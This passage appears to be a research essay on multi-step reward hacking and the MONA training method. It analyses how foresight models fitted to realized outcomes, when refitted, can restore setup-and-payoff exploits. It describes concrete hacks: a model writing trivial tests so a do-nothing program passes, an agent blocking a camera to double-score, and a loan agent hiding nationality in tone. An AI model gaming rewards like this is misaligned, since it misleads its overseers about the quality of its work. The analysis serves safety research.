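# Foresight models trained on realized outcomes and the return of multi-step reward hacking

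## Multi-step reward hacking and rewards based on predicted value

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward signal scores what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers have used it on games and robots and now use it on large language models, including models that work through long tasks with software tools. The score comes from a count, a test suite, or a rating by a person or another model, and it rarely matches exactly what the developers want. Under enough training pressure, an agent tends to find behaviour that scores well but that the developers don't want.

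A reward hack is behaviour that exploits such a gap. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. This definition includes the many cases in which nobody has understood the behaviour yet. For example, a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear gets good ratings from them.

Some reward hacks take several steps. One way to stop an agent from learning them is to reward each step for its predicted future value and never pass later rewards back to earlier steps. An obvious source for these predictions is a model trained on how past episodes turned out. Whether the hacks return through that model depends on how reward reaches an early step.

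### One step or several

In a single-step hack, the agent earns a high reward with one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are, in the paper's words, "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high reward. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a whole chat reply or program can be one step.

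The clearest example from Farquhar and colleagues is a coding environment called Test-driven Development. A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem in plain English. It first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then writes the program. Its reward for the program depends mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passes. A frozen copy of the same model grades the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem.

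After about 500 training steps, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned a multi-step reward hack. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. The test is correct, but its input is already sorted, so the agent's program passed by returning the input unchanged.

Neither half of this works alone. The grader would score ten good tests just as highly as the trivial ones, and the do-nothing program would fail decent tests. Writing the tests is the setup action, which earns little reward itself but makes a later exploit possible, and writing the program is the payoff step, where the exploit is rewarded.

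The same environment also has a single-step hack. The agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer from a list, which works no matter how good the tests are. A penalty of 0.002 per character of code discourages this, since such lists make the program longer.

Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long plan can take the agent into situations no person has seen before. They compare this to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. Such confusion does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward only roughly matches what people want,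 a baffling strategy with a high score might be brilliant or might have broken the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which.

The claim that single steps are easier to judge is a practical one, and it depends on keeping the steps small. Multi-step reward hacking has become a less hypothetical concern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists multi-step gaming of evaluators among the forms of reward hacking in language-model agents.

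### How late reward reaches early steps

An agent learns a setup action that earns nothing extra because ordinary reinforcement learning trains on more than the reward of the current step. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a primer on the subject, sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run through the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps to its policy:

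$$V(s_t) = E[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\,]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $E$ is the average over chance events and the agent's own random choices. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes nothing essential. The sum splits after its first term, and the result is a form of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s_t) = E[\,r_t + V(s_{t+1})\,]$$

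The value of a state is the reward it brings now plus the value of the next state. A reward at the last step of an episode therefore raises the value of the state before it, then the one before that, and so on back to the start. The agent can learn that an early step mattered without being told. Reinforcement learning gets most of its ability to plan this way, and the calculation is the same whether the agent earned the final reward legitimately or by reward hacking.

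Methods that adjust a neural network directly have the same effect. They make each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. A proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* shows why rewards from before the action should not count. Language model training is often cruder about credit assignment, the problem of finding which action caused an outcome. Zhang (2026) surveyed work on this problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Reward tends to arrive only at the end, and common algorithms such as GRPO and REINFORCE give every token, or word fragment, the same credit. Agents' episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, so if one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes an episode fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Likewise, when an episode scores well because of an exploit, the action that set up the exploit gets as much credit as every other action.

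### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains each step only on that step's own reward, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps. Myopic training alone would often produce an agent with no foresight, so each step's reward also includes an approval term. An overseer, meaning a person or trusted system whose judgement guides the training, estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and this estimate goes into the step's reward straight away.

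An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, $r(s_i,a) + E[V(s_{i+1})]$. A MONA agent picks

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \,[\, r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\,]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The approval stands exactly where the value of the next state used to stand.

The code change is small. The experimenters collect episodes as usual, cut each one into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward does not already contain it, and run the ordinary update. A small calculation illustrates the effect on the coding example. Suppose an agent with good tests passes 70% of them, an invented figure, while an agent with trivial tests passes all of them. The calculation counts only the quality of the tests, which has a weight of 0.1 in the real experiment, and the share of tests passed, which has a weight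 of 1.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied and correct | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial and correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.3. Under MONA the two kinds tie, and nothing pulls the agent toward the trivial ones.

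The real experiment had the same result. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran ten random seeds for each method. Both methods received identical rewards, and the grade for the tests served as the approval. The ordinary agents reached a higher measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on good tests that the experimenters had held back, where the MONA agents did better. The MONA agents also encountered trivial tests during training, but training did not reinforce those tests. The ordinary agents had feedback on every step too, so step-level feedback alone did not prevent the hack.

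Gemini was already good at such problems, so the experimenters left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. They suspect that this subtly changed what the model explored. Because of this set-up, the result is poor evidence of how often a production system would find such a hack, though it is good evidence for the mechanism.

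They also prove a theorem about incentives. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the agent's action to states of the world and on to rewards. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. This holds exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that training counts for that action. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA counts only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step, so the agent has a control incentive only on those two and the state they depend on.

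A MONA agent gains nothing by setting up a later payoff, but it can still gain by looking good now. If a persuasive but false explanation leads a human rater to expect good results, approval goes up and training reinforces the explanation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method does not address single-step hacks.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. A setup action may look useful to the overseer for good reasons and accidentally put the agent in position for an exploit. A model might also pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, even if this reward doesn't encourage them. In a toy decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so a shorter horizon does not always mean a lower return. The proof also depends on there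 being no arrow in its diagram from later states to the approval. If the overseer waited to see how the episode ended before approving, that would add such an arrow, and the result would no longer hold.

The method also limits an agent's ability. An agent that learns only plans whose purpose the overseer can see will probably never play a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues, who published the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, meant it for later systems whose strategies people could no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

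### Camera Dropbox

The paper has two other environments. In Loan Applications, an agent can covertly include an applicant's nationality in a summary, and episodes again have only two steps. Episodes in Camera Dropbox can have up to 50. Camera Dropbox is a toy grid world, usually four squares by four, with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera beyond the right-hand edge points along the bottom row toward the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

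The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The observed reward, which the agent trains on, gives 1 for each box in the hole. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box and minus 1 for each further one. If the agent pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can put one box in the hole without ending the episode and then push in the other. It then gets 2 points of observed reward and 0 of ideal reward for the boxes, while the intended behaviour earns 1 of each. Each step also subtracts 0.01, which is too little to remove the hack's advantage. A hack that took all 50 steps would still net 1.5, and the intended behaviour always nets less than 1.

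Farquhar and colleagues used the value function of the best policy under the ideal reward as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. In the first set of experiments, they solved the grid exactly and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With noiseless approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera, but with longer horizons it learned to. Noise made the short-horizon agents worse at the task, though even with a lot of it, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack.

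An agent given no approval could solve the task only with a longer horizon. At a horizon of one step, it hacked less than an agent given very noisy approval, so bad foresight can lead to more hacking than no foresight.

The second set used a neural network and PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with ten trials per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from the data released with the original paper, not from a new replication. Ordinary PPO ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

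Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA agents avoided the hack only because they never came across it. They started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. In three trials, the agent learned to stop blocking the camera in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

However, the 99.9% figure depends on an approval function derived from the ideal reward. No real designer would have such a function, and one who could write down the ideal reward would have little need of MONA. Outside a toy world, approval has to come from something like human ratings, a hand-written rule or a foresight model, which is a trained model that scores a step by how much it should help the rest of the episode.

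Heath made a small start on the last of these by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then using the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most configurations used a single seed. Heath attributes the result to too little training. The absence of hacking is also hard to interpret, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to hack. The classifiers also learned from labels that already separated hacks from honest runs, which again is more than a designer would usually know.

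The easiest label to obtain for a foresight model is the realized outcome. Developers can run many episodes, record the reward each one reached, and train a model to predict that reward from the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues warn against approval that depends on the observed consequences of an action. But a model trained on old episodes predicts the consequences of a new action, as a human overseer would, rather than observing them. In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from the rest of the current episode into the model's score, so the control-incentive theorem still seems to apply.

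But the approval takes the place of the value function. The same paper proves that if the approval equals the value function of the best policy under the given reward, one-step training produces a policy that is just as good under that reward. The paper presents this as reassurance that MONA can in principle match ordinary reinforcement learning. In Camera Dropbox, however, the best policy under the observed reward blocks the camera, so approval of this kind would teach the agent to block it. This leaves open what a MONA agent learns when its approval comes from a model trained on outcomes that include exploits.

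## How far a prediction depends on outcomes

How much an overseer's approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves in its environment varies with how the overseer arrives at that approval. Farquhar and colleagues call this outcome dependence and treat it as a key variable. Assuming perfect optimization, they generally expect more outcome dependence to raise observed reward, partly through reward hacks, and to reduce safety, because training can then find strategies that people understand less well.

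Approval depends on outcomes directly if the overseer waits for the episode to end, and indirectly if the score comes from a model trained on how earlier episodes ended. Such a model would give an exploit's setup action the same score even if the exploit stopped earning reward in the current episode, but it would have scored the action differently if the exploit had never earned reward in the training episodes.

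### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, "in roughly decreasing order of safety benefit". In the first, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step if it would help them do so. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who plans to push one box into the hole does not need a box in front of the camera, so the agent gets no approval for blocking it. The agent can still gain from a step that only looks helpful, or from one that helps both the overseer's plan and an exploit. This construction is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.

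Judging a plan is usually easier than making one and carrying it out, so the overseer can instead predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues think this will often be the right choice, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. Such approval still rewards persuasive single steps and setup actions for which the overseer sees an innocent use.

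An overseer who wants to allow more strategies can have a stronger forecaster make the prediction, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent can then also earn approval for an exploit that the forecaster foresees but the overseer doesn't.

The other three constructions use trials. In one, the overseer finishes the episode, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they get. The agent then gains nothing from exploits that the overseer would almost never complete, but the overseer might complete one without realizing it. For example, if the camera is blocked, the episode continues after a box goes in, and an overseer who mistakes this for a fault might push in the other box. This gives the agent an incentive to nudge the overseer toward the step that completes the exploit. Hacking did return when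 Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the episodes.

If the agent finishes the episode in a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Real simulators leave things out, so exploits that need the missing features earn no reward. At the far end of the range, the overseer lets the real episode run, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. This rewards every hack that ordinary training rewards, so MONA no longer helps.

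Heath reads this list as a conjecture that every move toward outcomes makes an agent less safe. Farquhar and colleagues don't go that far. They don't prove the order, and they leave mapping the range in a realistic setting to others. One possible exception is a market whose traders know every exploit. It could be more dangerous than a trial by a careful overseer who never completes an exploit, although the list ranks the market as safer.

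### Where a trained model belongs

The list has no entry for a foresight model trained on realized outcomes. Elsewhere in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues allow approval from a learned model, much like the reward models that developers train on human feedback. But they rule out several methods that generate scores for steps automatically from what happened afterwards. The network could be the same in both cases, and only the labels differ. With enough data, a network that learns from realized outcomes approximates

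$$f(s,a) \approx E[\,R \mid s, a;\ \pi, M\,]$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the label reward, the reward or measurement used to turn the rest of the episode into a label. The continuation policy $\pi$ finished the training episodes, and $M$ is the environment in which it did so. Changing $R$, $\pi$ or $M$ can change what the network learns.

Suppose an agent in Camera Dropbox can either push a box into the hole in full view of the camera or push a box into the camera's line of sight. Under MONA, the honest push gets a credit of 1, and blocking the camera gets whatever the foresight model predicts. Leaving out the small cost of each step, three models with the same architecture would give these results:

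| Who finished the training episodes | Label reward | Credit for the honest push | Credit for blocking the camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent that had learned the hack | Observed | 1 | 2 |
| A careful person who pushes in only one box | Observed | 1 | 1 |
| An agent that had learned the hack | Ideal | 1 | 0 |

The model that learned from the hacking agent's observed rewards is near the outcome-dependent end of the range. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value function of some policy, MONA produces a policy that does at least as well as that one under the given reward. If developers kept retraining the foresight model on the newest agent's episodes, each round would repeat this improvement. The process would essentially be policy iteration, a standard form of reinforcement learning, even though no single update passes a later reward back to an earlier step.

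The model trained on the careful person's episodes resembles the construction in which the overseer finishes the episode. Under this model, blocking and the honest push would score the same, except that blocking takes extra steps, which lower its score. If the person had pushed in the second box often enough, blocking would have scored higher.

The model with ideal labels learned from the same episodes as the hacking agent's model and depends on outcomes just as heavily, but it gives blocking no credit. It therefore doesn't fit naturally in the range, which orders models by safety only if the reward that measures the outcomes is flawed. Heath's classifiers also had ideal labels, so that experiment is weak evidence about foresight models trained on observed reward.

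The environment matters too: in a copy of the grid where boxes couldn't block the camera, no training episode would contain a double score.

A decision can also depend partly on a foresight model and partly on human judgment. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, describes a range from supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes. One example is an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train it on business returns, or have it imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. Between these, the adviser could imitate people's choices but use a black-box predictor of long-term metrics to choose among actions that look similarly good. Ought expects most systems to fall between the two ends.

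Using the predictor only to break ties is less cautious than it seems, because a setup action can do best when the grader's scores are tied. In Test-driven Development, the grader scored varied and trivial tests equally, and a predictor trained on the rewards for the finished programs would have favoured the trivial ones.

### Traders who foresee the hack

Farquhar and colleagues use the Loan Applications environment to show what can go wrong with a strong forecaster. The agent must rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. An agent therefore scores best by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

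Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this through tone. One application came from a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, and according to the data, the right decision was to accept it. In its summary, the agent mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent instead warned about how little disposable income she had.

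Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well each summary will score. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without pointing out that the designers wouldn't want this. The overseer then gives the summary high approval without waiting to see the loan decision, and the agent learns the hack.

So it isn't enough to forbid approval that depends on observed consequences, since the market satisfies that rule. The paper isn't entirely consistent here, because another passage includes prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. That passage says the main thing to avoid is the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post on the method objected that traders might correctly guess that a step leads to whatever counts as a good outcome without understanding how. Someone agreed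 in reply that, with a market, one can no longer say that individual people understand the strategy.

If the traders' bets pay out according to the flawed reward, an accurate price includes the value of the exploit. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would have a reason to bet against the summary if payouts depended instead on a careful later investigation. A foresight model has the same problem when its label reward is flawed. Making the model more accurate doesn't help, because it gets better at recognising which steps lead to a rewarded exploit.

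### Forecasters who learned from outcomes

One might object that all foresight comes from outcomes. Programmers know that weak tests let bugs through because they have seen it happen or heard about it from others who have. A language model acting as overseer learned from text written by people with such experience. If any influence from past outcomes made an approval signal unacceptable, no overseer would be acceptable.

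Farquhar and colleagues hold that feedback about the future should reach the agent only through paths that a trusted person can understand and approve. That person may have experience. Someone who predicts that a slanted summary will score well can also see why, and can refuse to approve it. A model trained to predict observed reward cannot distinguish a slanted summary from a good one with the same score, because a high score counts as good in its labels no matter how the agent got it.

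This is a good reason to treat a human overseer differently from a foresight model, but the difference is one of degree. People understand some plans fully and others only in part, and they sometimes approve of things because they have worked before. An overseer who gets a weekly report on which summaries led to high scores might slowly come to prefer the slanted ones without knowing why. That overseer would give the agent nearly the same incentives as a foresight model trained on realized outcomes.

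Steven Byrnes describes a sharper rule in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay about an earlier version of the same idea. Under this rule, training signals never pass through a sequence of real actions and their consequences. On some steps, auditors stop the agent before it carries out its proposal and judge how reasonable the proposal looks. Their judgement is used to train only what the agent did since the previous step. Byrnes accepts that this would still teach the agent to make its proposals look better than they are, but thinks this is much less dangerous than rewarding it for gaining power in the real world.

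It is unclear how this rule applies to a foresight model. If the rule covers only the agent's own updates, a foresight model satisfies it, because the model can score a proposal before the agent acts on it. If the rule also covers the training of the model that produces the score, it excludes every foresight model trained on the results of the agent's real actions. That rule would be clear, but it would also exclude the model with ideal labels, which gave no credit for blocking the camera.

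Even supporters of MONA would let the overseer see some outcomes. In the discussion under the blog post, MONA co-author Rohin Shah recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. He thought this was mostly safe and would prevent silly errors, such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table.

Another exchange under Farquhar and colleagues' post was about a weaker model that evaluates a stronger one and is also trained on the task's reward. One reply argued that the stronger model would suggest exactly the actions that maximize reward, and the weaker one would carry them out. With only a little training, the weaker model would be motivated partly by long-term reward and partly by its initial values, with no guarantee about what it would do. Another reply said that training the evaluator only a little felt safer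 than training it a lot, "but not a lot safer".

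## How an exploit's payoff raises the value of the step that prepares it

A foresight model trained on realized outcomes gives each step a single score, even though the same step can lead to very different endings. That score approximates the average reward in the training labels, including any reward from exploits.

### The average of what happened next

Developers often fit such a model by minimizing its squared error. If $R$ is the label reward and $f$ is the model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the expected error has two parts:

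$$E[(R-f)^2 \mid s,a] = \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a) + \big(E[R \mid s,a]-f\big)^2$$

Changing the score doesn't affect the variance, so the error is smallest when $f$ equals the average label reward. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss for models that check a language model's reasoning step by step. The label reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a step's score approximates how often the policy succeeds from that step. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities. Cross-entropy is also smallest when the score equals the average label reward, so the choice of loss makes no difference for exploits.

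To see what exploits contribute, let $p$ be the chance that the continuation policy completes an exploit after the step. Let $H$ be the average label reward when it does and $B$ the average when it doesn't. Then

$$E[R \mid s,a] = pH + (1-p)B = B + p(H-B)$$

The last term, $p(H-B)$, is the inherited exploit value, the extra score a step gets because exploits that followed similar steps earned reward in the training data. The score does not separate this part from the rest.

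### An honest step worth 0.7

Suppose an agent can begin a task with an honest action, which has a measured value of 0.7, or with a setup action. After the setup action, the continuation policy completes an exploit with probability $p$ and earns 1. Otherwise it earns 0.5, because the setup is a poor start for honest work. Neither action earns immediate reward, so under MONA the choice between them depends on the approval.

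The label for the setup action averages $0.5 + 0.5p$. This exceeds 0.7 once $p$ is above 0.4. If the honest action is worth $V$, the general threshold is

$$p > \frac{V-B}{H-B}$$

The exploit distorts the model's scores even below the threshold. At $p = 0.3$, the setup action scores 0.65, of which 0.15 comes from the exploit, but the agent still learns the honest action. The hack appears in the agent's behaviour only if several conditions hold together.

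The setup action can score higher than the honest one only if the label reward gives the exploit a high enough value. In the example, the exploit receives 1. If it received 0.7, the setup action could at best tie with the honest one, even if every continuation completed the exploit. If it received 0, the setup action's score would fall as exploits became more common.

In this example, the continuation policy has to complete the exploit more than 40% of the time. That policy is the one that produced the labels, which may differ from the agent in training. An early agent might complete the exploit by accident one time in ten, and a later one almost every time.

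The model can value the setup action above the honest one only if its inputs help tell them apart. Suppose they don't, 20% of the training examples are setup actions, and $p$ is 0.9. The model then gives both actions the average value, $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.75$, so training favours neither. However, the model can learn to assign a higher value to any visible feature that tends to accompany the setup. In the Loan Applications environment of Farquhar and colleagues, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An agent that decides on cash flow alone averages 0.4, and one that uses nationality can reach 1. A foresight model that read only the summaries would not see the word "Welsh", but it could learn that summaries with a marked tone, favourable or unfavourable, tend to come before correct decisions.

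Finally, the setup action must score higher than the honest action once the immediate reward for each is included. A penalty of 0.1 on the setup action would raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, and a penalty of 0.3 would make it impossible to meet. But designers can impose such a penalty only if they recognise the setup action as suspicious.

Developers sometimes score a step by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state. Choudhury considers this because advantages often vary less and make training more stable. Using advantages doesn't affect the leak, because subtracting the same number from both actions' scores leaves the gap between them unchanged.

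### Why refitting matters

Suppose developers fit their first foresight model to episodes from an early agent that completes the exploit only 10% of the time. The model gives the setup action a score of 0.55 and the honest action 0.7. A test at this point would show that the model ranks the two actions correctly, and training on its scores would steer the agent away from the setup.

The agent still takes the setup action occasionally because it samples its actions with some randomness. It then chooses between completing the exploit for a reward of 1 and carrying on for 0.5. Completing the exploit from there takes a single step, and MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. It trains on the exploit's reward like any other immediate reward. Training might raise the agent's chance of completing the exploit after the setup action to 0.9.

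| Stage | Chance that the agent completes the exploit | Score for the setup action | Score for the honest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model, fitted to the early agent | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Agent has learned the payoff step, same model | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Model refitted to the new agent's episodes | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

After the refit, the setup action scores 0.25 higher than the alternative, and the agent learns both steps of the hack. The agent had first learned the payoff step from the exploit's reward. That reward then entered the new training labels and raised the refitted model's score for the setup action, although no update passed a later reward back to an earlier step.

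This is compatible with the control-incentive theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, because their diagram covers a single round of training with a fixed approval function. The diagram omits the earlier episodes that shaped the approval function, which is where the exploit's reward enters.

In Camera Dropbox, the payoff step remains attractive even when approval comes from the ideal reward. Suppose the camera is blocked, one box is already in the hole, and the agent is in position to push in the second. The push immediately earns an observed reward of 1. The approval reflects only the value of the resulting state, so it omits the ideal reward's penalty for the push itself. The remaining steps can subtract at most 0.5, so pushing still scores higher than holding back. The MONA agents in the experiments avoided the hack because their approval gave them no incentive to get into that position.

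How quickly the hack returns depends on how often the agent still reaches the payoff step. Choudhury's method trains the policy to choose actions the model scores highly, with a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the previous policy. Maximizing this objective exactly multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first action's score minus the second's.

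Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, an invented figure, and the agent starts out choosing the setup action in 10% of episodes. The first model puts the setup action 0.15 behind, which divides its odds by about 20 and leaves it in about 0.55% of episodes. Choudhury collects 10,000 episodes per round, so the agent would still take the setup action about 55 times. If those episodes are enough to teach the payoff step, the refitted model puts the setup action 0.25 ahead, which multiplies its odds by about 148. The setup action would then appear in about 45% of episodes, and in about 99% after one more such round.

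A penalty for moving away from the original policy would restrict the agent more, because the changes would not compound in the same way. Choudhury has good reason to tie each policy to the previous one, because the foresight model learned from that previous policy's episodes and becomes less accurate as the agent moves away from them.

Keeping old episodes in the training data delays the leak but may not prevent it. If the model averages setup episodes from the early and later agents, it values the setup action above the honest one once more than 37.5% of those episodes come from the later agent. Honest progress can also delay the leak. If the honest action's value rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the exploit would have to succeed more than 60% of the time for the setup action to have the higher value.

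### The case for refitting anyway

Developers could fit the model once and never update it, which would keep the setup action at 0.55 in the example. But an agent that trains for long against a fixed model tends to find steps that the model overrates.

Choudhury measured this with a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury trained the process reward model on 10,000 episodes and then used its scores to train the agent. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its scores from the process reward model kept rising. Retraining the reward model on the newer agent's episodes reduced the problem and let the agent improve further.

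Choudhury calls this reward hacking, but its cause differs from that of inherited exploit value. The process reward model mispredicted the reward that some steps would lead to, and fresh episodes corrected it. In the example with the honest step worth 0.7, the refitted model correctly predicts an average reward of 0.95 after the setup action, so more episodes would only make that estimate more precise.

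When an agent exploits a model's errors, measured success eventually falls, and the gap between scores and outcomes reveals the problem. No such gap appears when the agent exploits a flawed label reward, because measured success rises along with the scores. Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would reveal over-optimization, but all their scores rose together. Separately trained models would probably also agree about a rewarded exploit, since each would have learned the same true fact about the reward.

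Refitting the foresight model, the usual fix for one kind of reward hacking, therefore creates the conditions for another. Refitting is still reasonable when the label reward is sound, but otherwise each refit updates the model's predictions to reflect what the newest agent can exploit.

### Policy iteration in slow motion

Repeatedly refitting a foresight model amounts to policy iteration, done slowly if developers refit every few weeks. Each round first estimates how well the current policy does from each state and action, then changes the policy to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Actor-critic methods do much the same in smaller updates, with a policy called the actor and a value model called the critic.

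Choudhury's AgentPRM is explicitly a method of this kind. It runs the current policy many times on the same tasks, averages the returns that followed each step, fits the process reward model to those averages, and trains the next policy to score well on that model. The policy update uses only the current turn's score, with no later reward passed back, so it is myopic in the same sense as MONA's, although the scores come from outcomes.

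Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The tasks allow up to 30 actions, and success usually depends on several of them in sequence. These results show that one-step updates can improve multi-step behaviour when a learned value model predicts later outcomes. The starting policy could already solve most of the games, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy can learn long plans from scratch this way.

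The largest gain came in the second round. Choudhury suggests that the second process reward model was more useful because it had learned from more successful episodes. If the reward had contained an exploit, the same process would presumably have given the second model more successful exploits to learn from. Choudhury reports no such flaw in ALFWorld, so the experiment is evidence about how well the loop carries value back to early steps, but it doesn't show how often real agents would find exploits.

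### Two theorems about the wrong reward

Two theorems from Farquhar and colleagues make the connection exact. In Theorem C.3, the approval comes from $V^*$, the value function of the best policy, so a MONA agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \,[\, r^I(s,a) + E[V^*(s')]\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the Bellman optimality condition, which the best policy for a reward satisfies in every state.

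The condition depends only on $r^I$, the environment's reward, so the theorem holds whether or not this reward matches what the designers want. If the highest-scoring policy is a hack, a perfect value model rates its actions highest. Farquhar and colleagues call the theorem an "existence proof" that MONA can find the best policy for any task. For a hackable reward, the theorem also proves that suitable approval can bring back every multi-step hack that ordinary reinforcement learning would find under perfect optimization.

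Theorem C.4 covers approval from the value function of any policy $\pi$, not only the best one. It guarantees that in every state

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

The proof uses the policy improvement theorem. Taking the best-scoring action once and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same holds at every later step, so taking the best-scoring action each time can't lower the return. Farquhar and colleagues use this result to compare MONA with imitating an expert. Imitation yields the expert's performance, and MONA can improve on that by one step of policy improvement.

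Exact improvement chooses the best action in every state, including states the new policy would not choose to enter. In the example, the early policy completes the exploit 10% of the time. After one round of exact improvement, the policy takes the honest action at the start, but it also completes the exploit in the state that follows the setup action. When the developers evaluate this new policy, the setup action is therefore worth 1. The second round of improvement selects that action, so exact policy iteration finds the two-step hack in two rounds.

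A longer setup can take more rounds to learn. Suppose the exploit needs two setup actions in a row, and the agent can return to honest work worth 0.7 after the first. The agent learns the payoff step in the first round, the setup action just before it in the second, and the earlier setup action in the third. In general, after $k$ exact rounds the policy earns at least as much as an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead and then follows the original policy. With each refit, the system effectively plans further ahead, even though every update is still a one-step update.

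This suggests that exploits with more steps would take more refits to appear. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they varied the planning horizon directly. In a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could optimize without learning it. Designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest exploit needs, so they can't assume that any given number of refits is safe.

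Both theorems assume exact values and perfect optimization. A neural network fitted to limited data provides neither, and it may miss exploits that never occurred in its data. These errors can prevent a hack for a while, but they also make the approval worse at guiding honest work.

### Two sets of labels for the same episodes

Camera Dropbox makes it possible to compare a flawed label reward with the intended one. The two differ only in whether the second box adds or subtracts 1.

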